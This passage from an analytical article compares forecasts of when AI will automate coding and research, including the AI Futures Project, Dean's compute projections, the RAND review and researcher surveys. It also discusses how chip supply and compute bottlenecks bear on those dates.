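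That update added two ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, alongside the older one based on time horizons. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate of uplift was 2x, and he expected an automated coder to correspond to about 20x. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months, or roughly the spring of 2028.

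This short calculation doesn't include compute. It assumes that whatever has been driving uplift will continue, so a chip shortage would not affect the date unless somebody adjusted the doubling time by hand. The full model includes compute, but Halstead notes that its input data had not been updated since December 2025 and that he now expects more capital spending. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring, but they depend on guesses by the same few people, who acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

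The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They exclude government restrictions and voluntary pauses like those of 2026, so a reader who expects more such pauses should expect later dates than these.

Dean's *Compute Forecast* supplied the hardware figures for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. He expected the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Dean gave in-house chips only a small role. He thought that AI-designed chips specialised for inference would raise the average efficiency of the chips produced in 2027 to 2.4 times the H100's, compared with 2.2 times on the existing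 trend. At the growth rate he projected, the leading company's compute would increase by that 9% difference in less than a month.

Chip supply has so far kept up with this forecast. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million by then. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled that year. Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed at only 70–90% of the pace in its scenario, *AI 2027*. This is partly because the group now thinks AI was speeding up software research less in early 2025 than it had assumed. The scenario therefore seems to have been less accurate about AI's usefulness in research than about chip supply.

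*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, found that forecasts based on compute mostly point to the 2030s. Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. In the most recent large survey, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier. The 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of human labour, which also requires companies to adopt the technology, was 2116.

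Respondents in such surveys give a date without stating how fast they expect compute to grow, so nobody can work out how a change in chip supply would move the median. Sarma and colleagues also report that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. That is far more than any plausible effect of in-house chips.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | How compute enters |
|---|---|---|---|
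| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) | Training and experiments, with growth slowing over time |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, mid-2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 | Same model, with adjustments by judgement |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | One-month software tasks at 50% reliability | 2033, or 2029 without a slowdown | Determines the whole result |
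| Survey reported by Sarma and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 (median) | Not stated |

The dates in the table are for very different achievements. A model that completes one-month software tasks half the time might not be reliable enough to replace a company's engineers, and an automated coder could still be poor at most other work.

### Disagreements about chips and about AI research

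Forecasters disagree about chips mainly for the years after 2027. They have to judge how soon wafers, electricity or money will limit production, and what share of the chips a few developers can get. The answers are measurable, since chip sales, factory construction and capital spending become visible within months, at least roughly, and forecasters with opposing views can use the same figures.

The larger disagreement is over whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume they could not. In their main model, only experimental compute improves methods, so adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would not speed up progress. They say their forecast holds only while this assumption is approximately true, or until a software-only singularity begins, meaning a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and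 faster on the same hardware.

In a version of the model that also includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But this assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff had been. AI could make research labour grow much faster.

In the same equations, with the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, labour has about twice the weight of compute in improving methods. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 4.2-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to offset the slowdown fully. A developer could never hire people that fast, but it might well reach that rate for a while by using AI systems that do research, although these need chips too.

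However, this version assumes that labour can replace experimental compute fairly easily, which forecasters dispute. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that there is a good chance compute won't hold back such a feedback loop, though he presents this as a rough note in which he has limited confidence. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* disagrees, putting much more weight on shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. Extrapolating AI's economic impact would give full automation of remote work in around a decade, but the essay predicts that the trend will slow.

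Progress may also face limits that neither chips nor AI researchers can remove quickly. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research and development. If one experiment has to finish before researchers can design the next, a million researchers may have to wait as long as a hundred would.

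The two disagreements affect each other through their timing. Kokotajlo's forecast has AI taking over coding in 2028, about when OpenAI's 2025 forecast shows the company's compute growth slowing. If AI researchers can then make progress with the chips they have, the slowdown comes too late to matter much. If they can't, most of the progress needed to reach more advanced AI remains to be made when growth slows, and each further step takes longer. Someone who expects AI to automate research only in the late 2030s has to forecast a decade of chip production, and companies haven't yet published plans for most of the factories.
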